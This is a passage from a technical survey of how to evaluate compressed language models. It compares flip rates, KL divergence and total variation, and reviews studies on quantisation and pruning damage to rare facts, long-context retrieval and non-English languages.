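The experiments so far judged compressed copies by accuracy, perplexity or KL divergence, and the choice of measure sometimes decided which method ranked best. Accuracy and perplexity measure a single model's ability, while KL divergence measures how far the copy's outputs are from the original's. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) drew this distinction for language models in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. They argue that distance is the better test of a compression method because compression aims to imitate the original rather than improve on it.

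### How changes cancel out

Suppose that an original model and its compressed copy answer the same 1,000 questions.

| | Copy right | Copy wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 580 | 60 |
| Original wrong | 50 | 310 |

The original scores 64% and the copy 63%, so accuracy falls by one point. But 110 answers (11%) have changed, with 6% of all answers going from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Dutta and colleagues call each such change a flip. As *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026) points out, the flip rate is the sum of these two shares and the change in accuracy is their difference. Changes in opposite directions therefore cancel out in the accuracy figure but all count towards the flip rate.

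This definition leaves out questions on which the copy replaces one wrong answer with another. Dutta and colleagues left these out because two models rarely produce exactly the same wrong answer in free-form text. On multiple-choice tests, including them would have raised the flip rates by about 43% on MMLU and 19% on HellaSwag. These changes are worth counting if the copy needs to behave like the original.

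*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) reports an extreme case of cancellation. It tested Clef, a 27-billion-parameter model that picks one option from a fixed list, on 31,275 public questions. The Q4_K_M copy gave only six fewer correct answers than the original, but 436 answers had changed from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right, and more than a hundred from one wrong option to another.

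Changes can also cancel out in perplexity, as in the earlier two-token example. Dutta and colleagues showed this by adding random noise to the log-probabilities of Llama-2-13B. Noise with a standard deviation of 3 left perplexity at 5.70, but the share of tokens the model predicted correctly fell from 61.3% to 42.5%, and KL divergence rose from 0 to 1.86.

The illustration overstates the problem. Perplexity can stay at 5.70 only if the noisy probabilities are not rescaled to add up to 1. With rescaling, noise that is unrelated to the text raises the average loss by exactly the average KL divergence. The llama.cpp figures for Llama 3 8B come close to this at low precision, where the Q2_K copy had a mean KL divergence of 0.445 and its log perplexity rose by 0.448. For Q8_0, the divergence was 0.0014, but log perplexity rose by only 0.0004. Perplexity understated the divergence most in the builds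 where the divergence was small.

### Flips in five chat models

Dutta and colleagues tested five chat models with 6 to 70 billion parameters, three from the Llama-2 family and two from the Yi family. They quantised the models in six ways and ran seven multiple-choice or word-prediction benchmarks. The table gives MMLU results for the smallest and largest Llama-2 models, which scored 47.2% and 63.2% before compression. SmoothQuant and the 8-bit method from the bitsandbytes library round activations as well as weights.

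| Method | 7B: accuracy (points) | 7B: flips | 70B: accuracy (points) | 70B: flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 8-bit | +0.08 | 0.6% | −0.01 | 0.3% |
| bitsandbytes, 8-bit | −0.30 | 4.2% | −0.55 | 3.3% |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | −2.36 | 13.6% | −0.24 | 3.7% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | −0.62 | 7.5% | −0.76 | 4.1% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | −0.58 | 8.3% | −0.45 | 4.3% |
| bitsandbytes, 4-bit | −1.51 | 10.7% | −0.78 | 5.7% |

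Most of the accuracy changes are under one point, which a developer would usually dismiss. The flip rates separate the methods much more clearly. Three copies of the 7B model are labelled "8-bit", but their flip rates differ by a factor of more than 20.

Flips were more common on harder tests. They were also common on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model solves in several written steps. An 8-bit copy of Cohere's Command R+ scored 69.5% on GSM8K, the same as the original, although 12.4% of the answers had flipped.

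Dutta and colleagues found the same pattern with pruning. They removed the last blocks of Llama-2-13B one after another, as Gromov and colleagues had done when they found that MMLU accuracy stayed nearly flat. Accuracy again changed little at first, but the flip rate rose almost linearly from the start. The stable accuracy in Gromov's results therefore doesn't mean that the deleted blocks did nothing. Pruning with Wanda also produced a steady rise in flips.

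Whether flips matter to users is harder to establish. Dutta and colleagues tested the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations, and GPT-4 graded the replies out of 10. Llama-2-70B scored 7.43, and its six quantised copies scored between 6.80 and 7.23. But the copy that scored 7.23 was the 8-bit GPTQ one, which had flipped only 0.3% of MMLU answers, so a drop of 0.2 may be mostly noise. Two quantised copies of the 13B model scored about 0.3 higher than the original. The researchers also read replies from the 70B model and found that the 4-bit copy ignored instructions more often and made more mistakes, though they call this judgement subjective.

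### Why as many answers improve as get worse

Gains nearly balance losses, even though a random disturbance can turn a right answer into any of three wrong ones but can correct a wrong answer in only one way. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the answer margin, the difference in probability between the model's first and second choices. A small disturbance can swap these choices only when the margin is small, and margins are smaller when the model is wrong. In Llama-2-70B, the average margin on MMLU was 0.76 for right answers and 0.43 for wrong ones.

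We can use their figures for the 4-bit bitsandbytes copy of this model to work through the arithmetic for 1,000 questions. The original model gets 632 right and 368 wrong. Compression changes 5.0% of the right answers, so 32 become wrong. It also changes 13.2% of the wrong answers, or 49. About half of these, 24, become right, which is more than the third expected by chance, presumably because the right option was often the model's second choice. Accuracy therefore falls by 0.8 percentage points, while 5.6% of answers flip between right and wrong.

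The balance between answers that become correct and answers that become wrong depends on the original model's accuracy. If it answers nearly everything correctly, few wrong answers can improve, so losses have to outnumber gains. Likewise, if the original refuses 99% of the harmful requests in a safety test, at most 1% of the responses can change from compliance to refusal, so any flip rate above 2% must lower the refusal rate.

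### Flips without any compression

An uncompressed model can also change its answers when it runs with a different server program, graphics processor or batch size. These changes alter the order in which the computer adds numbers, and because it rounds intermediate results, a different order gives slightly different totals.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, measured how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers to 25,282 benchmark questions flip when the model is unchanged. Running the same command twice flipped 1.3% of the scored answers. Changing the program, the hardware or the number of processors flipped 2.4% to 2.8%. Dutta's experiments have no such baseline, so some of their flips may not have been caused by rounding the weights.

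Blagojevich and Sunderland found less noise in Clef and a smaller sister model, probably because both models give a single decision rather than a long written answer, where one early difference can spread. They compared runs of 2,400 questions each and counted every change in the chosen option.

| What changed | Smaller model (9B) | Larger model (27B) |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of llama.cpp, 16-bit | 0% | 0% |
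| Server program, 16-bit | 0.25–0.33% | 0.54–0.67% |
| Restart of the NVFP4 server | 0.83% | 0.92% |
| Weights rounded to Q8_0 | 0.88% | 1.04% |
| Weights rounded to Q4_K_M | 5.79% | 3.50% |
| Weights and activations rounded to NVFP4 | 5.79% | 5.67% |

All the 4-bit builds changed clearly more decisions than any source of noise did. For Q8_0, the difference from the noisiest restart was one decision in the smaller model and three in the larger one.

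Kübler and colleagues also object that a flip rate does not show whether a copy is worse. In their tests, rounding the weights and activations of Llama-3.1-8B to an 8-bit floating-point format flipped 8.7% of the answers and left accuracy unchanged. Rounding the key-value cache and the attention computation to 8 bits flipped 9.0% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. They recommend a one-sided version of McNemar's test, published in 1947. If the copy is as good as the original, each flip is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. In the example with 60 losses and 50 gains, an equally good copy would have 60 or more losses out of 110 flips about 20% of the time, so the one-point fall in accuracy is weak evidence of a real decline. With ten times as many questions and the same proportions, that probability would be about 0.1%.

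The test depends on pairing the answers question by question. Treating the two accuracies as independent samples would overstate the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2 in a typical case, so real losses would be mistaken for noise. With pairing, Kübler and colleagues could detect a drop of 0.3 points in a 70B model.

Their objection is decisive when the question is whether the copy is worse, but not when someone wants to apply the original's test results to the copy. For that purpose, 8.7% of answers flipping is a real difference regardless of direction, although compression caused only the part above the 1% to 3% of ordinary noise.

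### Counting changed tokens

Token flips can be measured on any text, whereas flips on test questions require questions with known answers. A token flip occurs when the original and the copy have different most likely next tokens at the same position. Both models read the same preceding text, so an early disagreement does not affect later positions. This procedure, called teacher forcing, produced the llama.cpp figures.

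It also gives a third measure of distance, total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

$$\mathrm{TV}=\frac12\sum_v\lvert P(v)-Q(v)\rvert$$

*Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), a study of llama.cpp formats, uses total variation distance as its main measure because it is easy to interpret. It is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

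Neither total variation nor KL divergence can tell us whether a particular token flips. Take two positions where only two tokens are possible.

| Original | Copy | Total variation | KL divergence | Most likely token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.55, 0.45) | (0.48, 0.52) | 0.07 | 0.010 | changes |
| (0.95, 0.05) | (0.88, 0.12) | 0.07 | 0.029 | stays the same |

Total variation is the same in both cases. KL divergence is three times as high in the case without a flip, because it depends on the ratio between the old and new probabilities, and the unlikely token's probability more than doubled.

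*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) proves that a token can flip only if the total variation at that position is at least half the original model's margin. For a rival to overtake the leading token, the leader's loss and the rival's gain in probability must together cover the margin, and neither can exceed the total variation. A flip therefore needs a total variation of at least 0.05 at the first position, where the margin is 0.10, and at least 0.45 at the second, where it is 0.90. Meeting this condition does not guarantee a flip. A change from (0.55, 0.45) to (0.62, 0.38) also has a total variation of 0.07, but it widens the margin.

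### From divergence to flips

The relation becomes much more regular over many positions. Felicio measured it on 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The nine families of alteration were simple rounding, GPTQ, AWQ, SparseGPT, Wanda, magnitude pruning, rounding of the key-value cache, removal of whole blocks, and random noise added to the weights. The test texts included mathematics problems, exam questions and Wikipedia articles, and the measurements covered 54 pairs of a model and a text.

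Within each pair, the share of flipped tokens grew roughly with the square root of KL divergence. The two-token case shows why. Let $p$ be the probability of the leading token and $g=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ its lead on the log-odds scale. Compression shifts this lead by a small amount $\varepsilon$. To a first approximation,

$$\mathrm{TV}\approx p(1-p)\,\lvert\varepsilon\rvert,\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\approx\tfrac12\,p(1-p)\,\varepsilon^2$$

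KL divergence has no linear term in $\varepsilon$ because its slope is zero at the original model. Fisher scores also rely on this. At the position with (0.55, 0.45), the lead is 0.20 and the shift is 0.28 towards the rival. The formulas give 0.069 and 0.0098, close to the exact values.

A token flips if the shift points towards the rival and is larger than the lead. Let $\rho$ be the density of leads near zero, so that a share $\rho\lvert\varepsilon\rvert$ of all positions has a lead smaller than the shift. Compression pushes leads down about as often as up (Felicio's median was 50.4% down), so half of these positions flip:

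$$\text{flip rate}\approx\tfrac12\,\rho\,\lvert\varepsilon\rvert$$

The flip rate grows in proportion to the size of the disturbance, $\varepsilon$, and KL divergence grows in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. The flip rate therefore grows in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

The measured exponents were close to one half, averaging 0.48 to 0.53 depending on the text. The llama.cpp figures for Llama 3 8B, which Felicio did not use, also fit the square-root rule. From Q4_K_M to Q2_K, mean KL divergence rises by a factor of 14, whose square root is 3.8, and the share of changed tokens rises by a factor of 3.6, from 8.1% to 28.9%. The rule fails for very heavy damage because the share of changed tokens can't exceed 100%. Simple rounding to 2 bits flipped 94% to 100% of the tokens in Felicio's tests.

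Halving the KL divergence therefore removes only about 29% of the flips, which matters when a paper reports only KL divergence. Felicio checked this on Google's Gemma 3 models. Quantisation-aware training reduced KL divergence to between 0.29 and 0.57 times its value under ordinary 4-bit rounding, but reduced flips to only between 0.55 and 0.77 times their value under the same rounding.

At a given divergence, the compression method had little effect on the number of flips. Within one model and text, all nine families of methods stayed on average within 5.5% of a common curve relating flips to divergence. Only block removal differed reliably, with about 5% fewer flips than expected from its divergence.

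### Why KL figures from different texts don't compare

Two texts can have the same reported KL divergence but different numbers of flips, because the reported figure is an average over tokens, while flips depend on the square root of the divergence at each token. Suppose two texts have 100 positions each. In text A, every position has a divergence of 0.01. In text B, four positions have a divergence of 0.25 and the rest have zero. The mean is 0.01 for both, but the square roots average 0.1 in text A and 0.02 in text B, so text A should have about five times as many flips.

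Real texts also differ in how evenly the divergence is spread across tokens. In worked solutions to mathematics problems, most tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence, while in Wikipedia prose it is spread more evenly. Felicio measures this by dividing the average of the tokens' root KL divergences by the root of their average KL divergence, which gives 1 for text A and 0.2 for text B. The median ratio was 0.38 for the mathematics problems and 0.75 for the Wikipedia articles. For the nine models scored on all four model-generated texts, switching only the text changed the number of flips per unit of root KL by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6. Across all models and texts, the range was about fourfold.

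Total variation avoids the problem because it is already proportional to $\varepsilon$ at every position and needs no root. It also converts into flips without any constant. Averaging $p(1-p)\lvert\varepsilon\rvert$ over all positions, with leads spread evenly at density $\rho$, gives

$$\rho\,\lvert\varepsilon\rvert\int_0^\infty p(1-p)\,dg=\tfrac12\,\rho\,\lvert\varepsilon\rvert$$

since $p(1-p)$ is the derivative of $p$ with respect to $g$, and $p$ runs from one half to 1. This equals the flip rate. An average total variation of 0.05 should therefore mean that about 5% of the tokens flip.

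In real models, small leads are more common than large ones, which raises the number of flips. More than two tokens also compete, and shifts in probability among the other tokens add to total variation without causing flips. These effects largely offset each other. Across the 802 copies, the median ratio of flips to total variation was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had ratios between 0.89 and 1.29.

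Felicio then asked how often a reader would pick the wrong copy by choosing the one with the lower divergence. The test used all pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10%.

| Pairs compared | Misordered by KL divergence | Misordered by total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

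KL divergence is therefore sound for ranking methods within one experiment, including the comparisons EvoPress makes during its search, but poor for comparing figures from papers that used different models and texts.

### Predictions that failed

Most of these results come from analyses that Felicio designed during the study, so the two tests with predictions fixed in advance are more informative. One of them ran eight of the original models on solutions to Python programming tasks, a kind of text the main study did not include. The square-root exponent and the ratio of flips to total variation stayed within their predicted ranges for all eight. The predicted range for the ratio was wide (0.76 to 1.29), but the measured values lay between 0.98 and 1.05.

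Three predictions about KL divergence did badly. The prediction that all families of compression lie within 5.5% of one curve failed in every model, with deviations of up to 43%. A formula for the number of flips per unit of root KL was off by more than the allowed margin in five models, and a constant in that formula fell outside its predicted range in four. The common curve failed partly because the criterion was strict, and only 38% of the earlier pairs would have met it. Pruned copies also spread their divergence more evenly over a program's tokens than most other copies did, so the same KL divergence corresponded to more flips. When total variation was used instead of KL divergence, the typical deviation fell from 7.5% to 2.7%.

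The other test used three new models, four kinds of text, and copies that ran with real low-precision arithmetic or came from public releases. The main study had only simulated the rounding. Of the 38 copies, 37 had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29. But for Mistral-Nemo on program code, the median over all copies was 0.91, below the predicted minimum of 0.99, and Granite, an IBM model, fell just short of the same minimum. When Felicio used one text to predict the flips on another, total variation was off by 9.5% to 15.6%, compared with a predicted maximum of 10%, and KL divergence was off by 34% to 53%. An 8-bit floating-point format produced invalid numbers in 10 of 12 runs, so it remains untested.

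Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, tested the ratio on Laya, a 421-million-parameter encoder that gives each of several named options a probability. For rounded copies on questions like those in Laya's training, the median was 0.92. On 800 questions from public benchmarks, the median over all kinds of compression was 1.75, although they had predicted less than 0.6. Laya answers these benchmark questions hardly better than chance, so its top option probably often has a tiny lead that is easy to overturn.

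Total variation did not track flips when layers were deleted from Laya. Deleting six layers changed only 0.9% of the decisions on familiar questions, but the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy rose from 5.9 to 39.2 percentage points. Dividing all the model's scores by a single fitted number, which can change every probability but never which option ranks first, reduced the gap to 3.6 points. Compression that mostly makes a model less confident can therefore produce a large total variation and few flips, and the errors from removing blocks are less like random noise than those from rounding.

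### What distance leaves out

None of these measures reflects how much a changed token matters. Felicio compared two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B that had the same KL divergence on the mathematics problems, 0.10, and nearly the same flip rate. The copy pruned by magnitude lost 33.3 points of accuracy, while the one pruned with Wanda gained 4.8. Changing "so" to "thus" in a worked solution is harmless and changing a 6 to an 8 makes the answer wrong, but each counts as one flip. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from published builds in *Displacement Is Not Direction*. They found that KL divergence tracked how often a copy disagreed with the reference much better than it tracked whether the copy did better or worse.

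Teacher forcing also doesn't show the replies a user would see. In a real conversation, the copy continues from its own tokens, so one flip changes the text that all later tokens depend on. If 1% of tokens flipped independently, a 200-token reply would be identical only 13% of the time. The true share is probably higher, because flips tend to cluster, as Felicio found. A reply with different wording can still have the same content, but a flip in the opening words can also turn a refusal into compliance, and then almost everything after it differs. A flip rate measured on fixed text doesn't distinguish these outcomes.

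The measures work best when the goal is agreement between models. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and a large model keeps those it would have chosen, which speeds up generation. In tests with the server program vLLM, Felicio predicted the share of accepted tokens from total variation with average errors of 1.1% to 2.4%. Predictions from KL divergence had errors of up to 5% on mathematics problems and 18% to 22% on code.

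### What a compression report should contain

A report on a compressed copy should start by identifying the original model, the compression method and its settings, the calibration text, the bits per weight and the program that ran the copy. The program matters because a fault in it can look like damage from compression. Kübler and colleagues saw a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.3-70B fall from 57% to 18% on their benchmarks in vLLM. When they spot-checked the same file in another program, the loss was much smaller.

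As well as the accuracy totals for the original and compressed models, the report should give the number of answers that changed from right to wrong, from wrong to right and from one wrong answer to another. Readers can then compute both the flip rate and McNemar's test. The report should also give the flip rate between two runs of the original model. Without it, readers can't tell whether a 2% flip rate is due to compression or to variation between runs, such as after a server restart.

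Felicio recommends that readers who can run both models on their own prompts count the flips, which takes no more computing than a divergence. For readers who can't, Felicio recommends reporting total variation separately for each kind of text. KL divergence is a useful addition when comparing several methods on the same model and text. Storing the original model's 64 most likely tokens at each position is usually enough, since this understated total variation by a median of 0.1%. The final scores should be computed at 32 bits, because at 16 bits the top two tokens were exactly tied at about 1% of positions, and the tie-break alone could produce a flip.

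The text should include the kind of prompt the copy will have to handle. If the copy is supposed to keep the original's refusals, the report needs harmful and harmless requests, full replies from each model, and a paired count of how the replies changed. The table for 1,000 questions can also be used for this count, with "refused" and "complied" in place of "right" and "wrong".

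## Task benchmarks: which abilities fail first

A copy that scores one point below the original on average may be slightly worse at everything, or it may have lost one ability almost completely. The claim that damage falls mainly on rare and atypical examples goes back to a 2019 study of image classifiers, *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, by Hooker, Courville and colleagues. They trained 30 networks for each kind of compression, to separate its effects from chance differences between training runs. The table shows their results for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The third column gives the number of classes whose accuracy changed significantly relative to overall accuracy. The last column gives the number of images, out of 50,000, for which the most common answer among the 30 networks changed.

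| Compression | Accuracy | Classes affected | Images with a new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | | |
| Rounding to 16 bits | 76.7% | 58 | 2,019 |
| Rounding to 8-bit integers | 76.5% | 119 | 2,093 |
| 50% of weights pruned | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 90% of weights pruned | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |

Pruning half of the weights lowered overall accuracy by less than a percentage point but significantly changed accuracy on 170 classes. The average loss among classes that got worse was far larger than the average gain among those that improved. About 50 classes would pass the significance test by chance, so the 58 found for 16-bit rounding are little more than noise. Pruning 90% of the weights affected about 600. Chance also inflates the image counts. Rounding to 16 bits barely alters a network, so most of the 2,019 images counted for it are probably ones on which any two sets of 30 networks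 would disagree.

The uncompressed networks correctly classified only 40% of the images whose answers changed after compression, against 77% of all images. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe a sample of 1,230 images without telling them which ones had changed answers. Of the images with changed answers, 44% required telling similar classes apart, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others. More of them also showed several objects (59% against 40%) or had a wrong or inadequate label (20% against 9%). These images are atypical because they are hard or ambiguous, not necessarily because they show rare things, so small answer margins could explain why the answers changed.

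### Rare facts

Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, tested the effect of rarity in language models. In four models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, they rotated the activations entering every weight matrix to spread out the outliers, then rounded them to 4 bits. The models then answered 2,000 trivia questions from memory. In Llama-3.2-3B, perplexity rose by 7%, from 7.81 to 8.36, while accuracy on TriviaQA, one of the two question sets, fell from 56.2% to 50.3%, a relative loss of 10%.

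They measured how widely known a fact is by counting how many of the other three original models could answer the question. Among questions a model had originally answered correctly, its compressed copy lost 43% to 51% of those that none of the others could answer, but only 6% to 9% of those that all three could answer, or 19% in the weakest model. Because the original model might simply have been less sure of obscure facts, they also grouped the questions by its confidence in the correct answer. Within each group, the copies still lost 38% to 56% of the least known answers and 9% to 12% of the best known. Rarity therefore seems to matter even when confidence is similar, although agreement among four small models is only a rough measure of rarity.

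Sathyanarayanan and Xu also argue, less convincingly, that compression removes knowledge instead of reshuffling answers, since each copy lost about 140 to 160 correct answers and gained only about 50. Losses would outnumber gains even under a random disturbance, because an open question has many wrong answers and a random change would rarely produce the right one. The loss of rare facts is also not specific to rounding. Random noise of the same size removed the same kind of fact, and in Llama-3.2-3B it removed more than twice as many at nearly the same perplexity.

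Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, found a seemingly opposite result. They had five models write biographies of 100 people and checked the claims. The 4-bit copies scored 1.3 to 2.1 points lower on average, and the largest drops, up to 3.7 points, were for the people most often mentioned in Wikipedia. The two results are compatible because the second counts points lost out of all questions. Suppose a model can answer 90 of 100 questions about famous people and 10 of 100 about obscure ones. If compression removes 8% of the correct answers about famous people and half of those about obscure people, the scores fall by about 7 and 5 points.

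Most of the drop in biography scores came from replies that made no checkable claim, which scored zero. Llama-3.1-70B wrote such replies 29% of the time at 16 bits and 52% of the time in a 4-bit format from the bitsandbytes library. The scores therefore fell largely because the model declined to answer more often.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

Two common ways to score a multiple-choice question are likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed options, and generation scoring, which checks the answer the model writes. Suppose a damaged model gives option A a probability of 2%, the other three options less than 1% each, and the remaining probability to irrelevant tokens. If A is the right answer, likelihood scoring marks the model correct, even though the model would almost never write "A".

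Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed one block at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored MMLU by likelihood and by generation. Only the earliest blocks seemed to matter under likelihood scoring, but removing middle or late blocks also lowered accuracy substantially under generation scoring. Both methods used the same questions, so neither missing knowledge nor harder questions can explain the difference. Some generated answers may have failed only because they were in the wrong form, and the comparison does not separate these failures from faulty reasoning.

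On GSM8K, where the model writes out its solution, middle and late blocks mattered a great deal. Removing a single block of Qwen3-8B lowered accuracy by more than 50 points in the worst cases, and blocks 6, 23 and 35 were among the most important. Within block 35, removing one of a few important attention heads lowered accuracy by about 60 points, while removing most of the others made little difference. On HellaSwag, scored by likelihood, removing an early block of Llama-3.1-8B lowered the score by up to 30 points, while removing a middle or late block had almost no effect. When the same model had to look up the value paired with a key, again scored by likelihood, removing one of the first few blocks lowered the score by up to 80 points, and removing a later block made almost no difference.

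The contrast fits the finding of Gromov and colleagues that mathematics suffers before exam knowledge, but the tests differed in more than the ability they measured, because the reasoning test also required the model to generate text. On MathQA, a mathematics test that Song and colleagues scored by likelihood, removing a block from Llama-3.1-8B lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 6 points. The need to generate text may therefore explain much of the apparent special weakness in reasoning, although a low starting score could also limit how far MathQA accuracy can fall.

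Tool use also requires generation, and a call with one wrong argument name may not run. *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* (2025) reports that quantisation preserved function calling and tool use better than most pruning methods did. The exception was Wanda, which did about as well as quantisation when it pruned individual weights without a fixed pattern. The original model also mattered, with InternLM2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-7B clearly ahead of Mistral-7B. The losses could come from the strictness of the test, since a small error that makes a tool call useless might not change a multiple-choice answer.

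### Removing experts

In mixture-of-experts models, the scoring method changes which type of compression looks best. Earlier studies, which used perplexity and multiple-choice tests, found that merging similar experts worked better than deleting some of them. *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on generative tasks, including code, mathematics and creative writing, and found that deletion worked better.

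Their explanation concerns the router. If it gives experts $i$ and $j$ the weights $g_i$ and $g_j$ for a token, their joint output is

$$g_if_i+g_jf_j=(g_i+g_j)\big(r f_i+(1-r)f_j\big),\qquad r=\frac{g_i}{g_i+g_j}$$

The router sets a new mixing ratio $r$ for every token, but a merged expert has one fixed ratio. The resulting error grows with the variance of $r$ and with the difference between the two experts, and no fixed ratio removes it. Deleting expert $j$ affects only the tokens that would have used it, and the router still controls the remaining experts separately. The analysis favours deletion in models with many experts, where each has a small weight and the mixing ratio varies a lot, but it does not prove that deletion always gives the smaller error.

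The REAP method scores each expert by the size of its weighted output, $g_j\lVert f_j\rVert$, averaged over only the tokens that use it. Suppose one expert processes half of the tokens with an average contribution of 1, and another processes 1% with an average contribution of 5. A method that ranked experts by total contribution would delete the second, whereas REAP deletes the first. This protects a specialised expert that the router rarely picks, provided that the calibration text includes some tokens that use it.

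Lasby and colleagues tested models with 20 billion to a trillion parameters. Deleting half of the experts from Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2 reduced accuracy on code generation by no more than 2%. Most models in the earlier block-pruning tests could tolerate only much smaller cuts. However, this result covers only code generation, so the deleted experts may still be needed for other requests.

### Copying, retrieval and the pattern of the error

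Trivia questions test what a model has stored in its weights. Sathyanarayanan and Xu also tested how well it can use information given in the prompt, using random tokens so that knowledge of language would not help. In the induction test, a token appears for the second time and the model has to output whatever followed it the first time. In the retrieval test, the prompt contains key-value pairs, and the model has to output the value for a given key.

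They rounded the residual stream after one block, without rotating it, and compared the result with random noise of the same size. The table gives the median share of the original accuracy that remained across four model families and three depths.

| Change to the stream | Induction | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 4 bits | 0.681 | 0.272 |
| Rounding to 3 bits | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Noise as large as the 3-bit error | 0.681 | 0.219 |
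| The 3-bit error with random signs | 0.695 | 0.188 |
| Rounding to 3 bits after a rotation | 0.980 | 0.694 |

Rounding to 3 bits destroyed the ability to copy, while adding noise of equal size left two thirds of it intact. Giving each rounding error a random sign had almost the same effect as adding noise, so the damage depended on the pattern of signs in the rounding errors.

The cause is that small values round to zero. On a symmetric 3-bit grid, the codes run from −3 to 3. If the largest value in a vector is 12, the step is 4, and every value between −2 and 2 becomes zero. Suppose the vector also contains 100 values of 1, which a later attention head adds up. Their sum should be 100, but after rounding it is 0. If each of the 100 errors had a random sign instead, the values would become 0 or 2, and the sum would be 100 give or take about 10. The individual errors are the same size in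 both cases, but the random ones mostly cancel out, while the rounding errors all lower the sum. A sensitivity score based only on the squared size of each error would be the same for both.

Perplexity did not show the full extent of the damage. In settings where it rose to only 1.2 to 1.5 times its original value, the models kept 95.9% of their original accuracy on induction but 55.4% on retrieval. Part of this gap probably arises because the retrieval test is harder, as the original models scored only 27% to 46% on it, against more than 95% on induction. The retrieval scores also have a margin of error of up to 6 points.

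The table shows results for unrotated activations, but developers who round activations to 4 bits often rotate them first. Without a rotation, 93% to 98% of the values entering the final feed-forward matrix round to zero at 4 bits. After a full rotation, only about 20% do, and they account for just 0.5% of the vector's squared length. The error then behaves much more like noise. When Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded all matrix inputs of Llama-3.2-3B to 4 bits after this rotation, induction fell only from 97.1% to 95.4% and retrieval from 52.0% to 43.7%. Bit width alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a quantised copy can still use its prompt.

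### Long documents

Mekala and colleagues tested how well models retrieve an item hidden in 64,000 to 128,000 tokens of irrelevant text. They used Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7, 32 and 72 billion. Accuracy did not fall significantly with the two 8-bit methods. The 4-bit methods lowered it by up to 16 points on average over the models, and by up to 23 points at 128,000 tokens. The task is the same at every length, so the growing loss comes from the length of the input. Mekala and colleagues suggest that rounding errors accumulate in the part of the model that encodes positions, but did not test this.

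Compression seemed to do less harm in a separate test, where models judged claims about whole novels. But the original models averaged about 30% and guessing scores 25%, so the average could fall only about 5 points before reaching chance. An 8-bit GPTQ copy of Llama-3.1-70B still lost 11.1 points on this test, with no similar decline in retrieval.

Results differed most with the 4-bit bitsandbytes format. On the same inputs from a 26-language version of the retrieval test, Llama-3.1-70B lost 59 points, while Qwen-2.5-72B gained 0.6. Size can't explain the difference, because the two models are about equally large, and in another comparison the small Llama model gained 0.6 points while the large one lost 32. Calibration data can't explain it either, because this format uses none. The cause must lie in how the format suits a particular model, but the experiments don't identify it.

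### Languages other than English

Thomas (2026), in *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, quantised Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B to 3 bits with GPTQ, using 128 English samples for calibration. In the Qwen model, perplexity rose to 1.35 times its original value on English text, 1.64 times on French and 4.37 times on Arabic. Thomas also ran a translated version of MMLU, on which guessing scores 25%. The last column of the table gives the share of the Qwen model's margin over guessing that remained after quantisation.

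| Language | Perplexity, copy ÷ original | Original accuracy | 3-bit accuracy | Margin kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.35 | 64.7% | 41.8% | 42% |
| Japanese | 3.04 | 52.1% | 30.7% | 21% |
| Korean | 3.49 | 50.0% | 28.1% | 12% |

Scores fell by 21 to 23 points in all three languages, but Japanese and Korean started lower, and the compressed model now does little better than guessing in either. As with rare facts, the drop in points does not show that the relative loss was larger where the model was already weaker.

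Thomas attributes the gap to the English calibration text. This is plausible, since GPTQ adjusts individual weights to the calibration inputs, but the experiment didn't include a copy calibrated on other languages. Calibration can't be the whole explanation, because the bitsandbytes format uses no calibration text and still did more damage in other languages. In the retrieval tests of Mekala and colleagues, it lowered accuracy by 14 points in widely used languages other than English and by 8.4 points in languages with little written material. No 4-bit method lowered English accuracy by more than 4.6 points. They found no consistent disadvantage for languages written in other scripts.

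With 8-bit formats, scores in every language group changed by between −1.3 and +1.9 points. Thomas also cites a study by Borgersen and Goodwin that found no special harm to other languages in Llama-3.3-70B when it was compressed with the K formats of llama.cpp. That result may differ from the one for 3-bit models with 3 billion parameters because the model was larger and used more bits, but Llama-3.1-70B collapsed in the bitsandbytes format, so size alone does not prevent damage.

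### Long reasoning

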